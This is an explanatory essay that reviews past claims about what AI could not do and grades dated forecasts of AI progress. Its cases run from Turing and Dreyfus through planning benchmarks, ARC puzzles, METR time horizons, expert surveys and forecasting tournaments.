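Cotra noticed an ambiguity in one of her forecasts only after AI had made progress on the task. She had predicted that AI probably wouldn't be able to write a paper publishable in a top mathematics or theoretical computer science venue by the end of 2026. By August, AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions, but several people doubted that the agents could explain the results well enough to write the paper. Cotra had mostly been thinking of the mathematics, so she considered her forecast beaten "in spirit". She could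 have avoided the ambiguity by making separate forecasts for the proof and the readable paper.

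## What became of earlier claims about what AI could not do?

Before AI research had a name, people were already listing things that no machine would ever do. Alan Turing collected some of these claims in his 1950 paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, including that a machine would never be kind, have a sense of humour, make mistakes, fall in love, enjoy strawberries and cream, learn from experience, use words properly or "do something really new".

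Turing didn't believe the claims about what machines could not do, and he said that people seldom gave evidence for them. He guessed that people had seen thousands of machines, all ugly and each built for one narrow purpose, and had concluded that machines had to be like that.

The strongest claims are that no machine could ever do a particular thing, and several of those Turing listed in 1950 have proved false. Programs learn from experience and make mistakes, and language models use words properly by any ordinary standard. Other items on the list remain as unsettled as they were in 1950, because nobody has said what would settle them. Turing thought that someone might conceivably build a machine that enjoyed strawberries, but that it would be idiotic to try. In 2025 people were still arguing about whether a machine could do something new, the last item on the list.

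### Chess and left turns

Hubert Dreyfus's main argument was about relevance, but people kept bringing up his remark about chess for decades. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation, he wrote that "no chess program can play even amateur chess". He was mocking Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who had forecast in the late 1950s that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years.

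In 1967, Mac Hack, a chess program Richard Greenblatt had written at MIT, beat Dreyfus. AI researchers were delighted and treated the win as a refutation. Dreyfus protested that he had only described the programs of 1965 and had never said computers couldn't improve.

He was right that the wording is "can", not "will". But the same report argued that a program searching through possible moves would soon face far too many, and that people avoid this problem by zeroing in on the part of the board that matters. Readers could fairly take that as a forecast that search would never produce strong chess, and that forecast was wrong. In 1997, about thirty years later than Simon and Newell had predicted, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by searching about 200 million positions a second.

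In *The New Division of Labor* (2004), the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane used driving as an example of a task that would be hard to automate. They wrote that "it is hard to imagine discovering the set of rules" that would reproduce what a driver does when turning left across oncoming traffic. Six years later, Google announced that its cars had driven 140,000 miles, with people on board to take over if necessary. In 2020, its sister company Waymo opened a driverless ride service to the public in Phoenix.

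Levy and Murnane's "hard to imagine" is weaker than "never", and their sentence is about rules. Nobody did write down a complete set of rules for the left turn. Engineers relied on detailed maps and on software that had learned from examples. As late as 2014, David Autor repeated a computer scientists' joke that Google's car drove on maps, not on roads. So Levy and Murnane may have been right about hand-written rules. But they were using the example to explain which work computers would leave to people, and Waymo can take passengers from taxi drivers regardless of how its cars learned to turn left.

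### Six frogs on a log

In January 2020, Gary Marcus published a list of simple problems that GPT-2, OpenAI's language model at the time, got wrong. In one, six frogs are on a log, two leave and three join. GPT-2 answered that there were seventeen frogs. When GPT-3 came out later that year, Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis wrote an article with a new list. One problem described a thirsty person who adds a spoonful of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it. In GPT-3's continuation, the person died. According to the article's subtitle, the model had "no idea what it's talking about".

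Benjamin Todd has reviewed these lists and reports that later models solved most of the problems. Marcus had presented the problems as symptoms of a flawed method, because he thought a system trained only to predict words would lack a working model of the world. He was therefore claiming that this method couldn't solve them, and he has never said that AI in general can't do such things.

Marcus later replied in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that his 2022 essay "Deep learning is hitting a wall" was about the limits of pure scaling, meaning bigger models and more data. He attributes much of the recent progress to symbolic tools, such as code interpreters and programs that verify results, which he had long recommended. He also objects that a graph of tasks completed half the time does not measure reliability.

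The point about reliability is good. He guessed that Anthropic's Claude Mythos would complete under 20 per cent of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, and the 15.8 per cent that Claude Fable 5 achieved is at least consistent with that. The point about tools is harder to accept as a general explanation, because counting seven frogs doesn't require a code interpreter. One can test it by switching the tools off and seeing what the models can still do, as some planning researchers did.

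### Can language models plan?

Planning is one of the two cases closest to workflow design. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues at Arizona State University, 2024) makes the best-known claim about it. The claim is narrower than the title. It is that auto-regressive language models "cannot, by themselves, do planning or self-verification". Such models write their answers one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. This is another claim about what one method cannot do, and the researchers thought the models could be very useful in planning if something else checked their work.

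The evidence came from puzzles in which a program can check every plan, such as Blocksworld, where a robot hand rearranges stacks by lifting one block at a time. Across several such puzzles, only about 12 per cent of GPT-4's plans ran without errors and reached the goal. GPT-4 did even worse when the researchers renamed the actions and objects, which makes no difference to an ordinary planning program. They concluded that GPT-4 was probably retrieving plans that looked similar.

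Kambhampati and colleagues doubted on theoretical grounds that a language model could reason in any principled way, because it spends the same time on each token however hard the question is. They also doubted that it could check its own answers. In a test on colouring the points of a network so that no two linked points share a colour, GPT-4 was no better at checking answers than at finding them. Letting it criticise its own answers made the results worse, because it sometimes rejected a correct one.

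The researchers' explanation for why so many people had reported that the models could plan applies directly to workflows. A planner needs to know what steps a job usually involves and to fit them together so that they don't interfere with each other. Language models were good at the first part. They could produce a sensible list for a wedding, but nobody found out whether the plan worked because nobody carried it out as written. In other demonstrations, the steps hardly affected one another, or a person kept prompting until the plan was right. A plan for the workshop could likewise contain every correct step and still hang two batches of hot plates on the same rail at the same time.

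The group's benchmark, PlanBench, shows what happened next. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, used 600 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks, and then the same problems with the names disguised. With no worked example in the prompt, the scores were:

| Model | Ordinary names | Disguised names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 35% | 0.2% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 63% | 0.8% |
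| o1-preview | 98% | 53% |

OpenAI had released o1-preview a week earlier, in September 2024, seven months after the claim. The model writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. To find its limits, the group then tested it on 110 larger problems that needed at least 20 steps, and it solved 24 per cent. Of the problems with no solution, it correctly labelled only 27 per cent as unsolvable and wrote complete plans for 54 per cent. It cost about 42 cents per problem, compared with 2 cents for GPT-4, while an ordinary planning program solved everything in about a quarter of a second for practically nothing.

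Valmeekam and colleagues called o1's result a "quantum improvement" but did not withdraw their earlier claim. They classed o1 as a new kind of model, a "Large Reasoning Model", and described it as an approximate reasoner rather than an approximate retriever like earlier models. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024), their follow-up, treats such models as much better than earlier ones at proposing plans, but still fallible.

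The group had some grounds for exempting o1 from its claim, though the exemption looks evasive because o1 also writes one token at a time. A footnote in the original paper had already said that training a model on step-by-step data changes the question, and the group published new results that a later model could overturn. It handled the failure better than most. The exemption still narrows the claim a great deal, because the leading models now all reason before they answer, and the remaining claim covers a kind of model that few people would choose for planning.

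Later models overturned the new results too. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) wrote 360 new problems in eight domains for *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*. Their Blocksworld problems had up to 477 blocks, compared with at most five in PlanBench. The models had no tools, and a program checked every plan. The best conventional planners, run for comparison, had 30 minutes per problem.

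| System | Solved, ordinary names | Solved, random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (conventional planner) | 234 | 234 |

GPT-5 produced one valid plan with 1,729 steps. The models had no symbolic tools, so such tools can't explain these scores directly, though developers may well have used automatic checkers in training.

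Familiarity explains some of the success. Gemini's reasoning showed that it often recognised a famous puzzle, such as Sokoban, under the random names. But in the four domains it never recognised, its total fell only from 141 to 134. Other models still depend heavily on names. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, 2026), renaming everything in short Blocksworld problems cut a language model's success rate from 67.5 to 40 per cent. The model never declined to answer, but it made more malformed and impossible moves. This dependence on names may matter in a trade with its own vocabulary, although even obscure jargon carries more meaning than a random string.

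Some of the old limits have held. Corrêa and colleagues asked only for a plan that works. Conventional planners still have a decisive advantage when the plan must be the shortest possible, and they use far less energy and can guarantee their answers. Even Gemini did much worse than the planners in some domains. For example, it solved 16 of the 45 problems about planetary rovers, while one planner solved 34.

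The 2024 paper's constructive proposal has held up better than the claim in its title. In the "LLM-Modulo" design, a language model proposes a plan and a set of external critics tests it. Some of the critics are programs that simulate the plan exactly. The critics report any faults, the model tries again, and the system outputs a plan only once it passes. The model can also help users fill in an incomplete request and help experts write the formal description that the critics need. An early version raised accuracy on some of the Blocksworld problems to 82 per cent with models that did badly alone.

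Strong models differ in whether they still need this help. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) describes a related system, in which agents turn a request into a formal problem, refine it and pass it to a conventional planner. On four PlanBench datasets, GPT-5.4 did much better inside this system than alone, reaching 100 per cent on three. Gemini 3 Flash averaged 97 per cent with or without it.

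Each of these problems comes with an exact goal and a complete list of the possible actions, including what each one requires and what it changes. As with METR's tasks, somebody has already decided which details matter. The claim that language models can't put steps in a workable order has been refuted, at least for the leading models, but ordering steps is only one of the abilities a workflow needs.

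### Chollet's puzzles

The abstraction case began in 2019, when the AI researcher François Chollet published a set of puzzles called ARC with his paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*. A solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The rule might be to fill in every enclosed shape. The difficulty is in deciding which of the colours, sizes and positions are part of the rule and which are irrelevant.

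Chollet wrote in 2019 that the puzzles did not seem approachable by "any existing machine learning technique (including Deep Learning)". His claim covered only the methods of that time, and it held for a surprisingly long time. GPT-4o scored about 5 per cent in 2024. Then, in December 2024, a version of OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5 per cent using an enormous amount of computing. Chollet accepted this as a breakthrough but denied that it was human-level intelligence, pointing to easy puzzles that o3 still failed. His view of the older method still held in March 2026, when language models that answered without a stage of reasoning remained poor at the original puzzles.

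A harder version, ARC-AGI-2, followed in 2025. The best entry in that year's competition scored 24 per cent, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that Yi-Chia Chen won the next competition with 91.25 per cent and that three other teams scored above 85 per cent. These systems had to run offline on limited hardware, so they weren't calling the largest commercial models.

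ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, is the most relevant to vague requests. It consists of small games with no instructions and no stated goal. The player has to press things, see what happens, work out the rules, guess what counts as winning and then plan a way to win. About 500 members of the public tried the games, and people could solve all of them. The first scores for AI were dismal. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives 0.43 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 0.18 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7. By September, GPT-6 Astra had solved nearly everything under one set of conditions:

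| Model | Standard harness | Developer's own settings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

The two columns differ in what the model can remember. In the standard harness, it keeps only the notes it writes. The other setup also preserves its hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had argued in July that the standard harness was holding its models back. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the widely repeated comparison of 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 mixes the two columns. Even with its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7 per cent with the fuller memory, 34 points above its best result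 in the standard harness.

The lower score is a poor measure of whether Astra can find the rules of a game, because a person who forgot everything between moves except a page of notes would struggle too. It may be a better guide to how Astra would perform on long jobs, in which one agent stops and another has to continue from a written record.

Another claimed limit failed at the same time. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* says that the organisers had expected people to remain more efficient than machines. They thought that even an AI that could finish a game might need far more exploration than a person. With the fuller memory, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful person on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many per level on average. The organisers reported this themselves and kept a narrower claim, that brute-force methods still need more actions.

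Astra's method is relevant to workflow design because Astra abstracted problems nobody had explained, then made a plan that included a check. In its notes, it reduced each game to a shorthand for where the objects were, how they affected one another and which moves to make in what order. When ARC Prize let it write code, it built tools for each game. In a maze with guards, it began with a program for finding a route, added rules for combat and then added a model of the moving patrols. It also wrote a script that compared its predictions with what happened.

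People can also supply such habits. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a competition system that uses short bursts of moves to test its guesses about a game, and keeps files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts. The system scored 75.56 per cent on ARC-AGI-3's public leaderboard with an openly available model running on a single graphics card.

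The organisers don't regard any of this as proof of general intelligence. They said at the launch that even a perfect score wouldn't prove it, so they haven't changed the standard since. Their reasons are that the games always respond in the same way to the same action and have fixed goals. The fixed goals matter more for the workshop. A player can discover a game's goal by playing it, and a wrong move uses up only one move, but no amount of experimenting with hot plates would reveal that the client wants to paint them.

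According to Faisal, the next version, planned for early 2027, will test whether AI can create new ideas. Because the organisers design each version around what current systems can't do, there will nearly always be an ARC test that AI is failing or one in preparation. The failures are useful for research, but they have been poor evidence of lasting limits. The first version lasted five years, the second less than two, and the third about six months if the fuller memory counts.

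### Doing something really new

In March 2025, Carlini listed four limits that his readers might believe in and asked them to commit to one in advance. Like Turing, he was collecting other people's claims, but he also reported failed predictions of his own. Around 2021, he had thought it obvious that a system trained to predict the next word could never stay coherent for more than a few paragraphs.

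The first limit was that language models can't generalise from a little data, so they could never learn a new board game from its rules. The second was that they can't produce anything better than their training data, and the third was that they can't reason more than a fixed number of steps ahead. He already considered all three partly wrong. He mentioned o3's results on ARC against the first, and a chess experiment against the second, in which a model trained on weak players' games played better than any of them. The case against the first and third has since become much stronger, because Astra learned games without being given their rules and GPT-5 wrote its 1,729-step plan.

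The fourth claim was that language models can't generate new knowledge and will "only ever be able to do things we know how to do today". Carlini thought this might be the last barrier, but he also saw that it was hard to state precisely, because most new things are old ideas applied in a new setting.

In October 2026, Anthropic published *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*. The 3-SAT problem is to decide whether some choice of true or false for each of n variables satisfies a list of short logical conditions. Trying every combination takes 2ⁿ steps. The faster methods known at the time still took about 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c above zero, and according to the Exponential Time Hypothesis, every possible method would. The new algorithm takes 2^o(n) steps, meaning that the exponent grows more slowly than n, so the hypothesis is false. One of Anthropic's internal Claude models found the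 core of the algorithm with no human input.

The fourth limit, taken literally, therefore no longer holds. Nobody had known how to solve 3-SAT this fast, and many researchers had based their work on the assumption that nobody could. Faisal also mentions the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge produced with Claude, but a person was involved in that proof, so the 3-SAT result is the clearer counterexample.

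As of late 2026, AI can make famous discoveries where a proof settles the matter, but it is much less dependable at inventing methods that only noisy experiments can test. The winning submissions in TasteVal contained no inventions, and the two models in Epoch AI's InnovationEval failed to match a recent human method. These results support the claim that AI can't yet do some kinds of invention, which is much weaker than the claim that models only recombine known ideas and never have a fundamentally new one. By the standard of that stronger claim, most published mathematics isn't new either.

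### The claims nobody remembers

Claims about what AI can't do are more likely to be remembered if they turn out to be wrong, so these examples don't show that every such claim will soon fail. Dreyfus's remark about chess became famous because a machine then beat him. If he had written instead that no program could run a good seminar, few people would bring it up.

Selective memory can greatly distort a list of past claims. Suppose people make 100 claims about AI's limits, and ten years later 40 have failed and 60 still stand. If writers remember nine in ten of the failures and one in ten of the rest, they will list 36 failures and 6 survivors. On that list, 86 per cent of the claims have failed, although the real figure is 40 per cent. A fairer count would check every claim in a collection fixed in advance, such as all conference papers from 2022 whose abstracts say that language models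 cannot do something.

Some earlier claims have held. Brooks said in 1986 that no single development would make programmers ten times as productive within a decade, and none did. Dreyfus was largely right that hand-written rules would not give machines common sense. Decades of work on rule-based systems produced useful specialised programs, but nothing that could hold an ordinary conversation. Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop. Because this is a theorem, it will also hold for any future AI that runs on a computer. The Exponential Time Hypothesis looked similar to outsiders, but it rested on decades of failed attempts to find a faster method, and a single success refuted it.

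Only some of the failed claims were about all machines. Turing's list contains several, and the Exponential Time Hypothesis was in effect another, since it covered every algorithm. Most of the rest were about a particular method. Some of these were wrong about the method itself, as Dreyfus was if he meant that search could never produce strong chess. Others may have been right about the method but still misled anyone who used them to predict what AI would do, because engineers stopped relying on that method. For example, nobody wrote out the rules for a left turn, and language models that don't reason first are still bad at Chollet's puzzles.

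This happens quickly when a company has a reason to change the method, as the seven months between "LLMs can't plan" and o1-preview show.

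## How accurate have dated forecasts of AI progress been?

Dated forecasts of AI progress have often been wrong, some too early and others too late. Some of the best-known people in the field gave dates for machines taking over whole jobs that were decades too early, while surveyed researchers expected AI to take decades longer than it did to do hard mathematics.

### Forecasts that came too soon

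In 1965 Herbert Simon wrote that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work a man can do". In 1985 computers kept accounts and played decent chess, but no machine could clean a hotel room. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky of MIT as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. Minsky later said the magazine had misquoted him. Both forecasts are easy to grade because they were so broad, and one job that no machine could do was enough to refute Simon's.

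Later failed forecasts need more careful assessment. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would obviously do better than them within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. Both deadlines have passed, and hospitals still train and hire radiologists. The Mayo Clinic's radiology staff had grown by 55 per cent by 2025. Software did become good at reading particular kinds of scan, but radiologists also advise other doctors, perform procedures and decide what a finding means for a patient with other illnesses. Hinton said in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the analysis of images.

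Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90 per cent of code in three to six months. Jessica Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions* grades this as false "in the relevant sense" and rejects the number of lines as a measure. Counting lines could overstate AI's share of the work. If AI writes 900 routine lines and a programmer spends all week on the other 100, AI has written 90 per cent of the code but done less than 90 per cent of the work. Amodei also did not specify whose code he meant, and an AI company could reach 90 per cent years before a bank does.

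Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines*, an unsigned list, contains 44 failed predictions by 30 people, including six by Elon Musk. Because it includes only misses, it can't show what share of forecasts miss.

### Grading other people's forecasts

In a 2022 review, the programmer Dan Luu took his forecasters from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists to avoid choosing them himself. One was Ray Kurzweil, who claimed that 86 per cent of his predictions had come true. Of 147 predictions, Kurzweil counted 115 as correct and another 12 as "essentially correct", meaning off by a year or two. Luu graded the list behind the claim himself and put its accuracy at 7 per cent.

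He blames Kurzweil's habit of assuming exponential growth nearly everywhere and rounding the evidence up to fit. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year, and that within a decade it would rise by more than a year every year, after which people could in principle live indefinitely. The actual rise was about 0.2 years per year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide. By 2016 Kurzweil had moved the date from 2011 to 2029.

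All the futurists from the Wikipedia list did badly. The physicist Michio Kaku scored 3 per cent and Patrick Dixon scored 10 per cent. For comparison, Luu added some people he remembered as good forecasters, which is a much less fair way to choose. The programmer Steve Yegge scored 50 per cent and the economist Bryan Caplan scored 100 per cent. Caplan mostly bet against other people's rash predictions and kept his own very conservative. His judgement may well be excellent, but the percentage of forecasts someone gets right also depends on how hard the questions were.

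In *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record* (2026), Luu examined the predictions of one of the most widely quoted critics of the AI industry. He asked ChatGPT for a list of Zitron's predictions, without asking for good or bad ones, then read or skimmed the posts it linked to. He dropped predictions that ChatGPT had misread, that could never be shown to be false, or that were almost certain to come true.

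Zitron's forecasts were about as inaccurate as the futurists', but his were too pessimistic. In a 2024 passage quoted by the forum user simianwords, he saw "no signs that the transformer-based architecture can do significantly more" (the transformer is the design behind nearly all language models). Models that reason before answering came out later that year. He thought Google's target of 500 million users for its Gemini chatbot was so unrealistic that somebody should be fired for it, but Gemini reached 750 million by the deadline. In November 2024 he called Meta "kind of a dying company", but its revenue grew by 22 per cent in 2025.

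Leaving out correct predictions can make any forecaster's record look worse, so Luu's exclusions are worth checking. Zitron predicted that OpenAI would either collapse or raise a lot more money. A Reddit user counted this as a failure because OpenAI hadn't collapsed. Luu points out that OpenAI did raise the money, so the prediction came true, but he excluded it because a company whose costs exceed its revenue has few other options.

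The arithmetic is on Luu's side. Suppose someone makes ten bold predictions at 99 per cent confidence, all wrong, and 990 safe ones at the same confidence, all right. The average Brier score, where 0 is perfect, is

(10 × 0.99² + 990 × 0.01²) / 1,000 ≈ 0.01

A forecaster's record can look excellent even if the forecaster was wrong about everything people wanted to know. The Zitron review relies on ChatGPT's search and Luu's judgement, and Luu says he wrote it after four hours' sleep and that it almost certainly contains errors. A second person could usefully regrade the same posts without seeing Luu's marks.

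After several misses, Zitron wrote that it wasn't "super useful to attach things to time", and according to Luu, he then made fewer dated predictions. Kurzweil kept giving dates but changed them, which also leaves later reviewers less to check.

### Surveys and tournaments

A fairer method is to put the same questions to many people in advance and keep all the answers. Katja Grace and colleagues did this with researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Three of the milestones from 2016 show how uneven the errors were:

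| Task | Median date given in 2016 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop assistant | about 2022 | No robot could do it in 2022 |
| Write a high-school essay that would get a good grade | about 2026 | Chatbots could by 2023 |
| Match the best students in the Putnam mathematics competition | about 2050 | AI was settling open research problems by 2026 |

Later surveys gave earlier dates for most of the milestones. In 2022 the researchers surveyed put an even chance on machines outperforming people at every task by 2060. A year later the date was 2047. A 13-year shift between surveys one year apart suggests that the 2060 forecast had little basis.

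The wording of the question made an even bigger difference. When Grace and colleagues asked in 2023 when machines would take over all occupations, the answer was 2116, 69 years later than the answer for machines outperforming people at all tasks. Some gap makes sense because people may keep jobs that machines could do, but one this large is hard to explain that way, since the survey asked when full automation would be feasible.

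Forecasting tournaments add probabilities and people who are good at using them. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute put questions about AI to specialists and to "superforecasters", who had excellent records in earlier tournaments. By the summer of 2025 some of the answers were in. The table gives the average chance that each group had assigned to the result that occurred:

| Result by mid-2025 | Superforecasters | Specialists |
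|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

On the Olympiad question, the superforecasters' Brier score would be 0.95 and the specialists' 0.84. An uninformed forecast of 50 per cent would have scored better, at 0.25.

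An earlier tournament, which the Berkeley researcher Jacob Steinhardt sponsored in 2021, had similar results. The forecasters expected the best score on the MATH benchmark to be about 13 per cent by June 2022, and it was 50 per cent. But they overestimated progress in making image classifiers resist deliberately altered pictures.

The four results in the table are closer to one surprise than four, because they all came from language models improving faster than expected. A forecaster who didn't anticipate that improvement would have been wrong about all four.

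### Twenty-four hours or a hundred

Most of these forecasters predicted whether something would happen, but in January 2026 Cotra predicted a quantity, so her error can be measured. She forecast the longest time horizon, at 50 per cent success, that any AI model would have at the end of the year. The leading model's horizon was then about five hours. Horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year, and at that rate the longest would reach somewhat under 20 hours, but she forecast 24 in case growth had sped up. She gave a one-in-five chance to a result below 15 hours and the same chance to one above 40.

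In February METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's set had 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, and the model had solved 14 of them at least some of the time. In March Cotra concluded that her forecast had been much too conservative. She now guessed that time horizons would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could still measure them.

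Kinniment and colleagues published METR's new results on 20 November. Faisal gives the figure for recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, as about a working week. If that means 40 hours, the errors are

40 / 24 ≈ 1.7 and 100 / 40 = 2.5

The January forecast was too low by a factor of 1.7, which put the result right at the edge of the range she had given. The March guess was further off, too high by a factor of at least 2.5. On this evidence, she overreacted to a single noisy measurement.

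A fairly small increase in the 40-hour horizon would reverse that. In ratio terms, the two forecasts are equally wrong at √(24 × 100), or about 49 hours. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for people's failed attempts at METR's tasks raises the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. An increase of that size would turn 40 hours into 51 to 59, making the March forecast the more accurate one. Corrections can also lower the horizons. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that fixing one mistake in the analysis cut recent models' horizons by up to 20 per cent.

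Both forecasts were also for the end of December, and GPT-6 Astra was already out in September. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, as METR now estimates, a horizon of 12 hours in early February would grow to a little under 100 hours by the end of December. The March forecast may therefore still prove more accurate.

In April 2026, Donahue (2026) tried a more formal method in *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?*. He fitted a line through the general test scores and time horizons of earlier models and used it to estimate a time horizon of 16 hours for Claude Mythos. The line fitted the newer models almost perfectly. But METR considered its own estimates unreliable above 16 hours, so if the true figure was much higher, METR couldn't have measured by how much.

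Even people who follow these numbers closely have both overestimated and underestimated progress within a year or so. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had taken seriously the arguments for very fast progress, which might have meant an eight-hour horizon by August 2025. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes. In a prediction that Taylor collected, Greenblatt expected the horizon to double about every 170 days and to reach two working weeks around the start of 2028. At METR's November rate of a doubling about every 110 days, a horizon of 40 hours in the autumn of 2026 would reach two working weeks by early 2027.

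*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario that a group of forecasters published in April 2025, has a similarly mixed record, with progress ahead of it on some measures and behind it on others. It forecast a score of 85 per cent by the end of August 2025 on SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software. A commenter in a thread by tdo noted that the best score that month was 75 per cent. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, puts the speed-up of research at Anthropic several months ahead of the scenario, and Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks the same evidence points to faster progress than the scenario's own team projected. Two weeks later, Naam calculated that the scenario's time horizons at 80 per cent success were more than 110 times as long as those OpenAI and Google found in their own work, though his comparison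 has the weakness discussed earlier, that staff already know the code.

### Sceptics who set dates

On 1 January 2018, the roboticist Rodney Brooks (not the Brooks who wrote *No Silver Bullet*) published a long list of dated predictions about self-driving cars, robots, AI and space travel, and promised to grade them every New Year until 2050. In many of them, he predicted that something would happen "no earlier than" a given year. They have held up well compared with the promises car companies were making at the time. One prediction looks too pessimistic. Brooks said that no driverless taxi service in a big American city would let passengers choose any pick-up and drop-off point, even within a restricted area, before 2032, but Waymo was offering such rides to the public in San Francisco by 2024. Brooks objects that remote staff help the cars when they get stuck. This is true, but he didn't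 specify in the original prediction how much help would disqualify a service.

A "no earlier than" forecast stays correct as long as nothing happens, so it is easy to get right in any field where progress is slow or promises are inflated. An early success can still refute it, as Waymo's arguably did. But a fair comparison with the optimists also needs the year by which Brooks expects each development to happen. He gave one for some of his predictions, including dexterous robot hands, which he expected to be generally available by 2040.

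*A Bear Case*, which Thane Ruthenis published on the forum LessWrong in March 2025, is more relevant to the dispute about workflows. Ruthenis predicted that reinforcement learning would make language models reliable tools for some fixed kinds of task, but that the models would fail badly on other tasks and the gains would not "meaningfully generalize" beyond work that is easy to check. Ruthenis expected more general AI to need a new idea, probably in the 2030s. Several readers gave this picture a 60 to 80 per cent chance of being roughly right.

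The evidence so far is mixed. AI has progressed most in mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check, as Ruthenis expected. But METR's reviewers saw models get better within a year at designing evaluations, which is a matter of judgement. Whether that counts as "meaningful" is up to the reader. One commenter asked for a probability on each claim, but a definition of "meaningfully" would have been more useful, because nobody can score the probabilities without one.

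The journalist Timothy B. Lee made a clearer commitment in 2010 with a bet about autonomous vehicles. It wasn't settled until 2026, and a single result is weak evidence of anyone's forecasting skill.

### Early on tests, late at work?

Each year, Taylor collects predictions about AI and grades the ones that have come due. Her latest review grades twelve predictions about 2025. Gary Marcus correctly predicted that no AI system would manage more than four of the tasks in his bet with Miles Brundage by the end of that year. Another prediction was partly correct, and the other ten were false or mostly false. Nine of those ten overestimated AI progress. The tenth, Taylor's own, underestimated it. In 2023 she suspected that a language model might learn to solve a particular word puzzle but would still fail on something similar that people find easy, and reasoning models later showed this was wrong.

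Some forecasts missed by more than others. One forecaster gave a 60 per cent chance that a model in OpenAI's "o" series would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics in 2025. None did, which gives the forecast a Brier score of 0.36, but AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems, in November 2026. Another forecaster expected AI to replace half of all white-collar jobs within six months, which did not come close to happening.

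Taylor also lists predictions for later years, and it is already possible to check a few of them:

- Julian Schrittwieser expected models to work autonomously for full eight-hour days by mid-2026. Opus 4.6 passed eight hours in February, at least on METR's kind of task and at 50 per cent success.
- OpenAI expected AI to make "very small discoveries" in 2026 and more significant ones from 2028. The 3-SAT algorithm came in October 2026.
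- Emad Mostaque expected AI to be probably better, faster and cheaper by 2026 at any job done on a screen. In November none of the six models that Hong tested met Epoch AI's standard for its own employees.

These three fit a tempting pattern, in which AI passes tests sooner than people expect and changes work later than they expect. Hinton's forecast fits too, since software learned to read some scans while the radiologists kept their jobs. So does an experiment that METR ran in early 2025. Economists and machine-learning experts predicted that AI tools would cut the time experienced programmers needed for a task by nearly 40 per cent. The programmers took 19 per cent longer. (The tools have improved a great deal since.)

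But there are too many exceptions to call it a rule. One forecaster in Taylor's sample expected a score of 75 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, by the end of 2025, and the best score was 37.2 per cent. *AI 2027* also forecast too high a score on SWE-bench. Zitron underestimated how many people would use Gemini, although using a chatbot is a much smaller change than handing it a job. For tests, who makes the forecast seems to matter at least as much, since enthusiasts tended to expect scores that were too high and the tournament participants expected scores that were too low.

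Even that contrast may come partly from the dates involved. By December 2026, a forecast that something will happen in 2050 can have failed only if the event has already happened. A forecast for the next six months fails whenever the event takes longer, and there is little time for it to happen early. Surveys of researchers include many distant dates, while executives tend to choose near ones. Researchers would therefore look too cautious and executives too rash even if both forecast equally well.

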